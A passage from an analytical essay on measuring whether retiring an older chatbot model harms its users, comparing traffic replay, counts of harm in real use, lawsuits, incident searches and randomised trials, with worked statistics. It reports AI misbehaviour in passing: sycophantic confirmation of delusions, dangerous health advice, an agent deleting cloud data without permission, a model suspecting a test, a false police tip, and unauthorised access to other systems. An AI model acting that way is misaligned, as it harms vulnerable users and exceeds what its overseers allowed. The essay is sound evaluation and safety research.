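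$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The fraction $r(5.4 \to 5.4)/r(5.4)$ compares the same model on the same traffic, so any departure from 1 comes from the environment. The fraction $r(5.4 \to 5.2)/r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ keeps the model and the environment fixed, and departs from 1 only because the traffic changed. These two errors can offset each other, so a forecast can be accurate even when both are large.

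Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed responses with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a problem they have since corrected. The forecast for emotional reliance was 3 times too low, so changed traffic can't account for all of that error either.

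Researchers may be able to reduce traffic error by sampling conversations from the weeks just before the forecast, because rates of misbehaviour change even while a single release is in use. Williams and colleagues sampled from a longer period and later thought this was probably a mistake.

### Running the old model again

A developer deciding whether to retire a model should replay the old model's recent traffic through both the old model and its successor. That traffic comes from the people whom retirement would affect. The quantity of interest is

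$$r(\text{old} \to \text{old}) - r(\text{new} \to \text{old}),$$

which is positive if the old model gives more undesired responses than its successor would have given to the same messages.

Running the old model again is useful, even though its original responses are already in the logs, because a flawed replay environment often distorts both models' results in a similar way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old model really fails 40 times in 100,000 and the new one would fail 30 times, a 25% improvement, but something in the replay environment halves every failure rate. The replay then shows 15 failures for the new model. Comparing those 15 with the 40 failures in the logs would suggest a 63% improvement. The old model produces 20 failures in the same environment, and comparing the 15 with those gives the correct figure of 25%.

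In data from Williams and colleagues, the real rate of harassing content rose slightly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, from 56.0 to 63.4 per 100,000. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was only 36.5, so comparing it with GPT-5.2's real rate would have suggested a fall of about a third. But the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was also low, at 37.6. Comparing the two simulated rates suggests almost no change, which is much closer to the real change.

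However, the cancellation is far from complete. Williams and colleagues publish both sets of simulated rates for nine kinds of forbidden content. For the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, comparing simulation with simulation reduces the average error in the predicted change only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4, and it increases the error for sexual content.

The comparison can still be distorted by anything that affects one model more than the other. If the replay environment handles web searches badly, it will distort the results for a model that searches constantly more than for one that rarely does. This would be a serious concern in a comparison between GPT-4o and a newer model that reasons and uses tools. A grader who favours one model's style would also bias the comparison, and rerunning it wouldn't remove that bias. A developer deciding whether to retire the old model can check the environment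 for each model separately, by comparing $r(\text{old} \to \text{old})$ with the old model's logs and $r(\text{new} \to \text{new})$ with the new model's. This is possible because both models already have real users, whereas before a release only the old one does.

OpenAI now uses the two-way comparison itself. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it had replayed GPT-5.4's traffic with the new model, but its replay software then changed so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model of the new generation. Two changes in forbidden content looked larger than chance. Undesired responses on mental health fell from about 0.03% to 0.02%, and undesired sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and did not adjust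 for testing many categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

The test it used also treats the two sets of responses as separate samples, although a paired analysis would use the data better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how informative a matched comparison can be even when failures are rare. The company replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks through GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, 73 times for the older model and 34 times for the newer one. OpenAI does not say how many tasks tripped both models. Even if none did, so uneven a split would occur less than once in a thousand times between equally safe models, and any overlap would make the evidence stronger. (One complication is that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning more often showed signs that it suspected a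 test.)

A developer that wants a weekly rate of harm per user, not just a rate per message, can sample users and replay everything each of them wrote in a week. If it samples messages directly, the heaviest users will dominate the result. Replaying a user's whole week still fixes the number of messages at what that user sent to the old model, so it will miss the effect if the successor would have led people to log off sooner.

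### Conversations that the old model has already shaped

A replay tests one response at a time, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. Suppose a user believes that their neighbours are spying on them, and the old model has agreed for thirty messages. The successor writes only the next reply. It may go along with a belief it would have questioned at the start, which makes it look worse in the replay than it would be in use. Or it may handle this conversation well but harm other users in a new way that never appears in the old model's conversations, so the replay makes it look safer than it is.

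One partial remedy is to look separately at the first message of each conversation, before either model has written anything. If the successor's advantage is about as large there as it is late in long conversations, the old model's earlier replies probably aren't distorting the comparison much. Another is to replay the successor's traffic through both models as well. If the old model does worse on both sets of prefixes, it is probably worse regardless of which model wrote the earlier replies. For a comparison of coding agents in July 2026, OpenAI drew its prefixes from a mixture of traffic from GPT-5.5 and an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model took seriously unwanted actions more often than the old one, and OpenAI found increases of a similar size when it monitored real use inside the company.

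Researchers could also continue the replay for more turns, with an AI model playing the user. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That finding may not apply to GPT-4o, because they compared neighbouring releases within one series, and the gap between GPT-4o and its successors is wider. Much of the concern about GPT-4o is also about what happens over weeks of conversation. A simulated user, however, may not react as a lonely or delusional person would.

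Replaying conversations also loses users' real reactions, which are useful evidence. No user sees a replayed response, so nobody objects to it, thanks the model for it or acts on it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' reactions.

Users also learn what a model will talk about, and they change what they ask when the model changes. Someone who loses an old model they were attached to might spend the first week trying to get its successor to act like it, and no conversation with the old model contains those messages. A replay therefore estimates how the successor would respond to people who behave as they did before the switch. This is a reasonable guide to the first days after the old model is retired, but a weaker one to the months that follow.

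### Tools whose state has changed

Replaying a plain chat requires only its text, but many models now search the web, read files and run code. A search repeated a month later returns different pages. The problem is worse for a coding agent, because a single task can involve hundreds of actions, each dependent on the state of files and servers at the time. A developer also cannot safely run an untested model on the live systems, since it might do the damage that the replay is meant to predict.

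Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having a second AI model play the part of the tools. When the model under test issues a command, the simulator writes the result that the command would have produced. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that an identical command can get an identical result
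- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed an AI judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

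This result is impressive, with two qualifications. First, the judge was GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might detect more simulations. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, OpenAI reports that simulated runs of GPT-6 Astra passed as real 42.6% of the time. Second, the simulator relies on the original conversation, which helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one, so an agent that misbehaves in a new way is the hardest to simulate well.

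### Harms too rare to appear

Random sampling finds common failures but misses rare ones. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no examples.

Comparing two models takes far more data than spotting a failure once. The real rate of unsafe responses on self-harm was about 5.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 for GPT-5.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need roughly four million responses from each model. A model that only one user in a thousand still selects may not have enough recent traffic for this, and generating and grading the responses would be expensive.

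The usual solution is to sample unevenly. A developer can replay every conversation that touches on suicide and only a small share of those about recipes, then weight the results to match the real proportions. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. The weighting preserves the main advantage of replay, but uneven sampling depends on finding the relevant conversations, and some of the most dangerous ones may never mention suicide directly.

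Developers could also combine replay with the technique that Angell and colleagues use to estimate a model's small chance of answering a given prompt harmfully. It could give a failure probability for each real prefix, even if no failure appears in the sample. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related shortcut, also tried on a small model, Qwen 3 4B. Developers still need deliberately difficult tests for the very worst outcomes.

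### What outsiders can do

Only the developer has the old model's real conversations. To see how well outside researchers could do without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations.

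Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private traffic, but they were still informative. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given way 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single result of this kind is therefore weak evidence about which model is safer.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) describe the limits of public chat data in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About two thirds of the conversations they sampled contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks as for other misbehaviour. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which graders use to judge whether it is being deceptive. Hiding that reasoning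 from the grader raised the average error on deceptive behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but the error rose much more for concealed uncertainty.

A clear advantage of public conversations is that everyone can use the same ones. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response showed any problem. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, an auditing tool built by Anthropic that generates its own scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but this doesn't rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

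An outside group could apply the same method to GPT-4o and a successor until GPT-4o leaves OpenAI's API in January 2027. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies in WildChat, so neither model under comparison would be continuing its own conversation. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain only a handful of failures on self-harm, so the group would do better to replay every conversation about distress, delusion or loneliness. It would learn how the two models respond to such messages without ChatGPT's instructions, filters and routing. It would learn much less about the long, intimate conversations that made GPT-4o controversial, because WildChat has few of them.

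## The case for counting harm in actual use

Developers' logs and users' own accounts contain the long, intimate conversations that public collections lack. Researchers who count harm in actual use search these records and compare how often it occurs with each model. The main advantage of this method is that they can see whole conversations, in which the model wrote every reply and the user reacted to each one.

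Sharma and colleagues grouped similar conversations in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality, and found that in most groups the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In one group, Claude confirmed users' delusional beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. This continued for 30 to 50 exchanges or more, as the users kept describing larger conspiracies.

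Real users also describe situations that a tester working from a list of known risks would probably not think of. In conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been near someone with the disease. It also recommended paraquat, a highly toxic weedkiller, to an untrained user without mentioning the danger or protective equipment.

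Counts of harm in actual use also cover the whole deployed system, including its filters, routing and memory, and they reflect how long people keep talking to each model. But differences in who uses each model and what they ask confound the comparison.

### Three years of donated health conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella obtained real conversations without OpenAI's help. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they recruited active ChatGPT users in four countries through Clickworker, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants exported their complete ChatGPT history, and a script on their own computer removed names and email addresses before they uploaded it. The 1,252 participants supplied 202,590 conversations, the earliest from December 2022. Of these, 15,555 from 754 people concerned health.

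The grader was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, so no OpenAI model judged the safety of OpenAI's answers. It rated each reply, in the context of the exchanges just before it, from 1 to 7 on three measures: how likely the reply was to harm someone's health, how severe the harm could be, and how good the safeguards were, such as advice to see a doctor. It then gave an overall safety score from 1 to 7. A conversation counted as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or below. One of the two researchers read a sample that included 128 high-risk conversations and identified a concrete failure in each of those 128. This supports the high-risk labels but does not show how many dangerous replies the grader missed.

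Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared models using the 14,420 health conversations in which a single model wrote all the replies. The table gives the share that were high-risk.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The share rose with each main release from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. GPT-5.2 broke this pattern, though not equally across countries, and its figures come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country. With 30 conversations, an observed rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 39%.

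Most of the rise came at the two ends of the series. The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 were almost the same in every country, with GPT-5 between 19.0% and 24.3%. This is the most direct public evidence from real use on whether GPT-4o was more dangerous than its immediate successor, and it gives no sign that GPT-4o was more dangerous for health advice. But most of these conversations were about symptoms, illnesses, fitness or general health information, and fewer than a fifth in any country were about emotional well-being, the subject on which GPT-4o drew the most criticism. The GPT-5 figures also probably mix the August version with the October update.

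GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, had the highest rates, between 30.1% and 40.6%. The gap may be partly due to differences between people who end up on a mini model and other users. Still, if retiring an old model would send some of its users to a mini version of the successor, a developer should include the mini version in the comparison.

### Why the rate may have risen

The simplest explanation for the rising rates is that people asked newer models riskier questions. Question type was more strongly related to risk than the model was. Questions about symptoms or specific conditions led to high-risk conversations 33% to 48% of the time, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella adjusted for question type and country, and the order of the models stayed the same. But questions of the same type can still differ. For example, ChatGPT users couldn't show GPT-3.5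 a photograph of a rash, so later models may have received requests for a diagnosis that GPT-3.5 never got.

Comparing the same people's conversations with each model removes the effect of lasting differences between users. Among 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, 19.0% of conversations with GPT-5 were high-risk, compared with 27.8% with GPT-5.1. This is better evidence than the comparison across all users, but people generally used GPT-5.1 later, when they may have trusted ChatGPT with more serious problems.

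Longer conversations could also explain the increase. If every reply carries the same independent risk, the number of replies needed to turn a rate of 19.0% into one of 27.8% grows by a factor of

$$\frac{\ln(1-0.278)}{\ln(1-0.190)} \approx 1.55.$$

GPT-5.1 could be as safe as GPT-5 per reply and still produce this gap if its conversations contained about 55% more replies. Comparing rates per reply would show how much of the gap comes from length, although GPT-5.1 may itself have lengthened the conversations.

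The way the researchers recruited donors may have made the older models look less harmful than they were. Everyone in the study was still using ChatGPT in the winter of 2025–26, so it could not include anyone who took bad advice from GPT-3.5 in 2023 and then gave up on chatbots or died. Donors had also had up to three years to delete embarrassing or painful conversations with the older models, but only weeks or months to delete those with the newest.

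Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude only that "risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded", which seems about right. Their data are good evidence against assuming that each new release gives safer health advice, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5.1 was more dangerous than GPT-5.

### What a user's history adds

The same advice can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a model read each user's earlier conversations and compile a profile of lasting facts about their health and circumstances, such as chronic illnesses, medication and family problems. They then gave the grader this profile and asked it whether each reply was safe for that person.

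A grader rated the risk of 5,657 conversations from 427 users, with and without the users' profiles. Adding the profiles raised the high-risk share from 29.3% to 44.9% overall, and by 13 to 17 percentage points depending on the country. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profiles were rated high-risk with them. In one, ChatGPT recommended heavy weightlifting to a user in India. That is ordinary fitness advice, but this user had a history of surgery on the small intestine, and the grader judged that lifting could cause a hernia or an internal tear. With the profiles, fitness conversations went from among the safest to among the riskiest.

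Part of the increase may come from the grader's instructions, which told it to look for vulnerabilities and let it take a point off for highly vulnerable users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella respond that the grader's separate ratings of likelihood, severity and safeguards also got worse, although the definitions of those ratings had not changed. This weakens the objection, but a grader that has read a list of someone's illnesses may rate everything more harshly. A stricter test would be to give the grader a different user's profile. If the scores dropped nearly as much, the effect would have little to do with the person's actual circumstances.

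Profiles can bias a comparison between model generations. They grow with every conversation, so the grader will generally have more information about people by the time they use a newer model, and may give that model a lower score for this reason alone. The published comparison of models avoids this problem because it uses the scores without profiles. A fair comparison with profiles would limit both models to the same amount of history. It would also need to record whether each model had access to the earlier conversations, since a model with no memory of an operation can't take it into account unless it asks.

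### OpenAI's figures from real traffic

OpenAI's own counts point the other way. In October 2025, it estimated how much less often ChatGPT gave responses in real traffic that fell short of its written standards:

| Subject | Estimated fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% |

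According to a footnote, the baseline for these figures is the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, so they describe an improvement from that version to another about seven weeks later. They do not compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, whereas the clinicians' ratings of difficult test conversations do.

The figures still allow an indirect comparison with GPT-4o. A fall of 65% leaves the October version with 35% of the August version's rate. If the estimate is right, the October version also did better than GPT-4o in real use, unless GPT-4o's rate on similar conversations was less than about a third of the August version's. For emotional reliance, GPT-4o's rate would have to be less than a fifth of the August version's. OpenAI could show which model did better by publishing GPT-4o's rate for the same weeks, because subscribers could still choose that model then.

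OpenAI did not disclose the rates themselves, the number of conversations behind them, the dates it compared or any margin of error. A fall of two thirds is probably too large to be ordinary week-to-week variation, but nobody outside the company can check.

The cause of the improvement is uncertain too. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and began sending sensitive conversations to safer models. It attributes the improvement on self-harm to both the new model and "additional safeguards". Some of those safeguards might have made GPT-4o safer as well.

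The relevant conversations are also hard to find. OpenAI estimates that roughly 10 in every 100,000 messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches all of these but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other messages (an invented error rate). It will flag about 110 of every 100,000 messages, and about 100 of those will be false alarms. A failure rate calculated over all 110 will mostly describe how the model handles ordinary messages. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

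The results from OpenAI and from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella may both be correct. OpenAI measured mental health conversations across two versions of GPT-5, while the donated conversations cover all kinds of health questions over three years and were judged by a different standard. A closer comparison would use only the donated conversations about emotional well-being, before and after 3 October 2025. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have released the subject and safety score of each conversation, so other researchers may be able to make this comparison if they can get the dates.

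### A rising trend among Claude's users

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead people to believe false things about the world, hand their moral judgments over to the model, or act against their own values. Their main sample of 1.5 million conversations covers a single week in December 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back they used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

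The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Signs that users had actually come to hold distorted beliefs or acted against their values also became more common in the summer, then declined at the end of the period. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May, but the timing alone does not show that the new generation was worse for people than the old one.

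Sharma and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They found that people had begun to talk more about high-risk subjects, such as relationships, but this explains only part of the trend, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Signs of vulnerability among users became more common too, perhaps because more vulnerable people had started to use Claude or to rate its answers, or because the same people had become more willing to reveal their troubles. The increase built up over several months, whereas a change caused only by a new model should appear more suddenly.

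A change in which interactions users rate could produce a trend even if neither the model nor its users changed in any way that matters for disempowerment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate 1,000 interactions in a month and 50 of them (5%) have disempowerment potential. A better model then makes fewer coding mistakes, so users submit 300 fewer angry ratings about broken code. The same 50 interactions now make up 7.1% of the remaining 700.

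Anthropic could narrow down the explanations by splitting each month's ratings by model. If the rate rose just as much in June among people still using an older Claude model, the new releases were probably not the main cause. If it rose only on the new models, they would be a more likely cause, although people who switch early may differ from those who don't. A developer who expects to decide whether to retire a model should prepare for this analysis by grading samples of each model's conversations while it still has them and keeping the counts.

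The ratings also show why complaints are a poor measure of harm. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to interactions with disempowerment potential. They did so even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, probably because they did not know it was false. Only users who appeared to have acted against their own values, and often regretted it, rated the interaction worse than average. An old model that flatters people more than its successor does could therefore cause more harm of this kind and receive fewer complaints.

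### What lawsuits can show

Lawsuits concern injury to people, which none of these counts measure directly. On 6 November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). One of the two organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), alleges that the model isolated users from the people around them and helped some users to die. The plaintiffs attribute four suicides to GPT-4o, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents.

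These are allegations, and a court may reject them. But a lawsuit can reveal evidence that researchers rarely see, including months of one person's conversations, what happened to that person afterwards, and what the company knew. One well-documented case can establish that a certain kind of failure is possible and can contribute to a death. A developer can then write a test based on the case and run it on both models.

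What lawsuits cannot do is show that GPT-4o had a higher harm rate than GPT-5, because they come without a denominator. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year when GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, only three months before the suits. Suppose that both models cause one death or serious injury for every 100 million weeks of use by one person. The numbers are invented:

| Invented example | Old default | New default |
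|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 400 million | 600 million |
| Weeks as default | 60 | 12 |
| Total use, in user-weeks | 24 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 240 | 72 |

The old model accumulates more than three times as many cases as its successor, although the two are equally dangerous. If seven of these 312 cases reached court at random, there would be about a 16% chance that all seven involved the old model.

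In reality, that chance would be much higher. Harm from a conversation takes time to develop, and a family then needs more time to find the transcripts and a lawyer, so almost any suit filed in November 2025 was likely to be about GPT-4o, however safe or dangerous GPT-5 was. The seven cases are also not independent, since the same lawyers selected them and filed them together. A fairer count would compare the two models at the same age. For example, it could include all events from each model's first six months as the default model, allow the same delay for filing suits, and divide by the amount of use. Even then, publicity about the early cases would probably make people quicker to suspect a chatbot in later ones.

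The people who reach a lawyer are also a tiny and unusual fraction of those at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite. Some of them would have died whichever model they used, or without a chatbot, so even a complete list of users who died by suicide would not show how many deaths a model caused.

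One event can lead to many lawsuits, so the number of suits is not a count of events. The law firm Edelson (2026) quotes a newspaper report of 30 new suits against OpenAI over one mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. Databases can also list the same event more than once. The seven suits over GPT-4o appear to have a second entry in the OECD's database, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), dated five days after the first, so adding up the entries would count those suits twice.

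### Incidents and the searches that find them

Incident reports also lack a denominator, and they depend heavily on who is looking. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

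This happened in a test, so it would not appear in any count of harm to Claude's users. But it shows that a model can act on the real world in a way that nobody intended and that the people affected may not notice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action the company had found, and describes the real-world impact as minimal. To judge whether Haiku 4.5 is worse than its successor in this respect, one would need to know how many similar tasks each model carried out and how often each submitted a form it should not have.

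An earlier Anthropic investigation shows how much a count depends on the search behind it. The company was looking for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some tests that had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth among those. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. An automated filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

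The public can finally see both how many transcripts the company searched, 481 million, and how many incidents it found, four. Dividing one by the other doesn't give a useful harm rate, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to break into anything. The better denominator is the number of tests in which it had that chance. A developer comparing two generations could run the same search over both models' real conversations from the same weeks, then publish how many incidents it found for each model and how many conversations could have led to that kind of incident.

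## The case for assigning users to models at random

A developer can remove confounding by assigning users to models at random. If a random half of the old model's users move to its successor and the other half stay, the two groups will, on average, contain equal numbers of lonely people, heavy users and people in crisis. Statistical adjustment can balance only the characteristics the developer recorded, but random assignment also balances those that nobody recorded or thought of. The two groups will still differ somewhat by chance, and the margin of error accounts for that.

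Unlike a replay, a trial also has the successor write every reply, for weeks, to people who react to what it writes. Some effects appear only over that time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager to befriend the user. After four weeks of conversations every weekday, people assigned warmer versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. In a parallel trial, a single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

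### Four ways to randomise

The most direct design is a trial among the old model's current users. The developer moves a random half of them to the successor, leaves the rest on the old model, and compares the two groups over a fixed period. Everyone in the trial had chosen the old model, so the result estimates how switching affects that model's users.

A developer that has already decided to move everyone to the new model can still randomise the order. In a staged release, a random tenth of users might switch each week while researchers compare them with the people still waiting. The comparison ends when the last group switches, so it will miss harm that takes months to develop. Keeping a small random group on the old model after everyone else has moved avoids this problem but raises a harder ethical question.

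If the developer doesn't want to force anyone to switch, it can invite a random set of users to try the successor. Researchers then compare everyone who was invited with everyone who wasn't. This comparison is fair, but it needs a very large sample because most people ignore invitations.

### Assigning people, and counting them where they were assigned

Picking a model at random for each conversation, rather than for each user, would be simpler and would allow a fair comparison of individual replies, but it could not show which model does people more harm. If someone talks to the old model on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, and hurts themselves on Thursday, nobody can tell which model contributed. Memory features may also carry material from one model's conversations into the other's. And a user who dislikes the new model could keep opening conversations until they got the old one.

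Even when the developer assigns people rather than conversations to models, some people will switch back to the old model if the product allows it. Researchers should still count them in the group they were randomly assigned to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models are equally safe and that each group of 1,000 includes 100 people who are deeply attached to the old model. In each group, 20 of the attached people and 9 of the other 900 come to harm during the trial. All the attached people assigned to the new model go back to the old one. If researchers counted people by the model they used, they would find harm to 49 of 1,100 people on the old model and 9 of 900 on the new one, even though 29 of 1,000 came to harm in each assigned group.

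| Invented example | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed, by assigned model | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) |
| Harmed, by model used | 49 of 1,100 (4.5%) | 9 of 900 (1.0%) |

Counting people by the model they used makes the old model look more than four times as dangerous, because it reintroduces the confounding that random assignment removed. The correct comparison, called an *intention-to-treat* analysis, groups people by the model they were assigned. It tends to understate any real difference between the models when many people switch back. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference in harm between the groups by the difference in the share of each group that used the new model, provided that assignment affects people only through the model they use. The corrected figure applies only to people who accept the model they are given, so it leaves out the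 users most attached to the old one.

People who stop using the product are a bigger problem, because any later harm goes unrecorded. A trial needs a way to reach them outside the chatbot, such as a survey. Of the people who began Kirk and colleagues' sessions, 91% stayed until the end, with no difference between groups, but they were paid to take part.

### How many conversations a trial needs

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of harmful events with the old and new models, the number of conversations needed in each group is about

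$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a fall from 100 to 50 events per 100,000 conversations, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.0015 / 0.0005², or about 47,000. Rarer events need far more:

| Old model | New model | Conversations per group |
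|---|---|---|
| 100 per 100,000 | 50 per 100,000 | 47,000 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 5 per 100,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 per million | 0.5 per million | 47 million |

In all three rows, the trial is large enough to produce about 47 harmful events with the old model and 24 with the new one. Precision depends on the number of harmful events, and conversations without one add very little. If the new model reduces harm by only a quarter, the trial needs about 220 events with the old model, and therefore almost five times as many conversations.

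Inviting users to switch models, rather than assigning them, requires a much larger sample. If an invitation persuades one user in ten to switch, and those users face average risk, a fall from 100 to 50 shrinks to a fall from 100 to 95 across everyone invited. Detecting the smaller fall takes about 6.1 million conversations per group instead of 47,000.

The formula also assumes that every conversation is independent. In reality, a person who receives one reply that reinforces a delusion is likely to receive more, so 20 conversations with one person carry less information than 20 conversations with different people. If each person has $m$ conversations, the required number grows by a factor of

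$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike one person's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than those of strangers) to 1 (always the same result). With 20 conversations per person and an invented $\rho$ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and 47,000 conversations become about 92,000, from 4,600 people. Very heavy users push it up further. If the standard deviation of conversations per person is one and a half times the average, the factor rises to 4.2, and the trial needs almost 10,000 people per group.

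GPT-4o's remaining users would have been enough for a trial measuring some undesired responses, but far too few for one measuring deaths. If 0.1% of about 800 million users still chose the model, that is some 800,000 people. At 20 conversations each over four weeks, a trial would have had 8 million conversations per group, equivalent to about 1.9 million independent ones after dividing by 4.2. That is enough to detect a halving from about 2.5 events per 100,000 conversations, and several of the undesired responses that OpenAI tracks in its replays are at least that common. At the invented rate used earlier for lawsuits, one death or serious injury per 100 million weeks of use, detecting a halving would take 90 million people per group for a year.

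Random assignment also makes it possible to compare distress among the users themselves. In ordinary logs, more suicidal messages to the old model may only mean that people in crisis prefer it, but in a trial a lasting difference must come from the assignment. OpenAI's figure is that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Detecting a fall of a fifth from that rate would take about 235,000 people per group, and GPT-4o probably had enough users for this. A lower rate in one group might not mean less distress, however, because people may confide less in a model they find cold.

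### The sycophancy update of April 2025

A fair randomised test can still lead to a bad decision if it measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fed their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive behaviour. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Before the release, the company tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the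 update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

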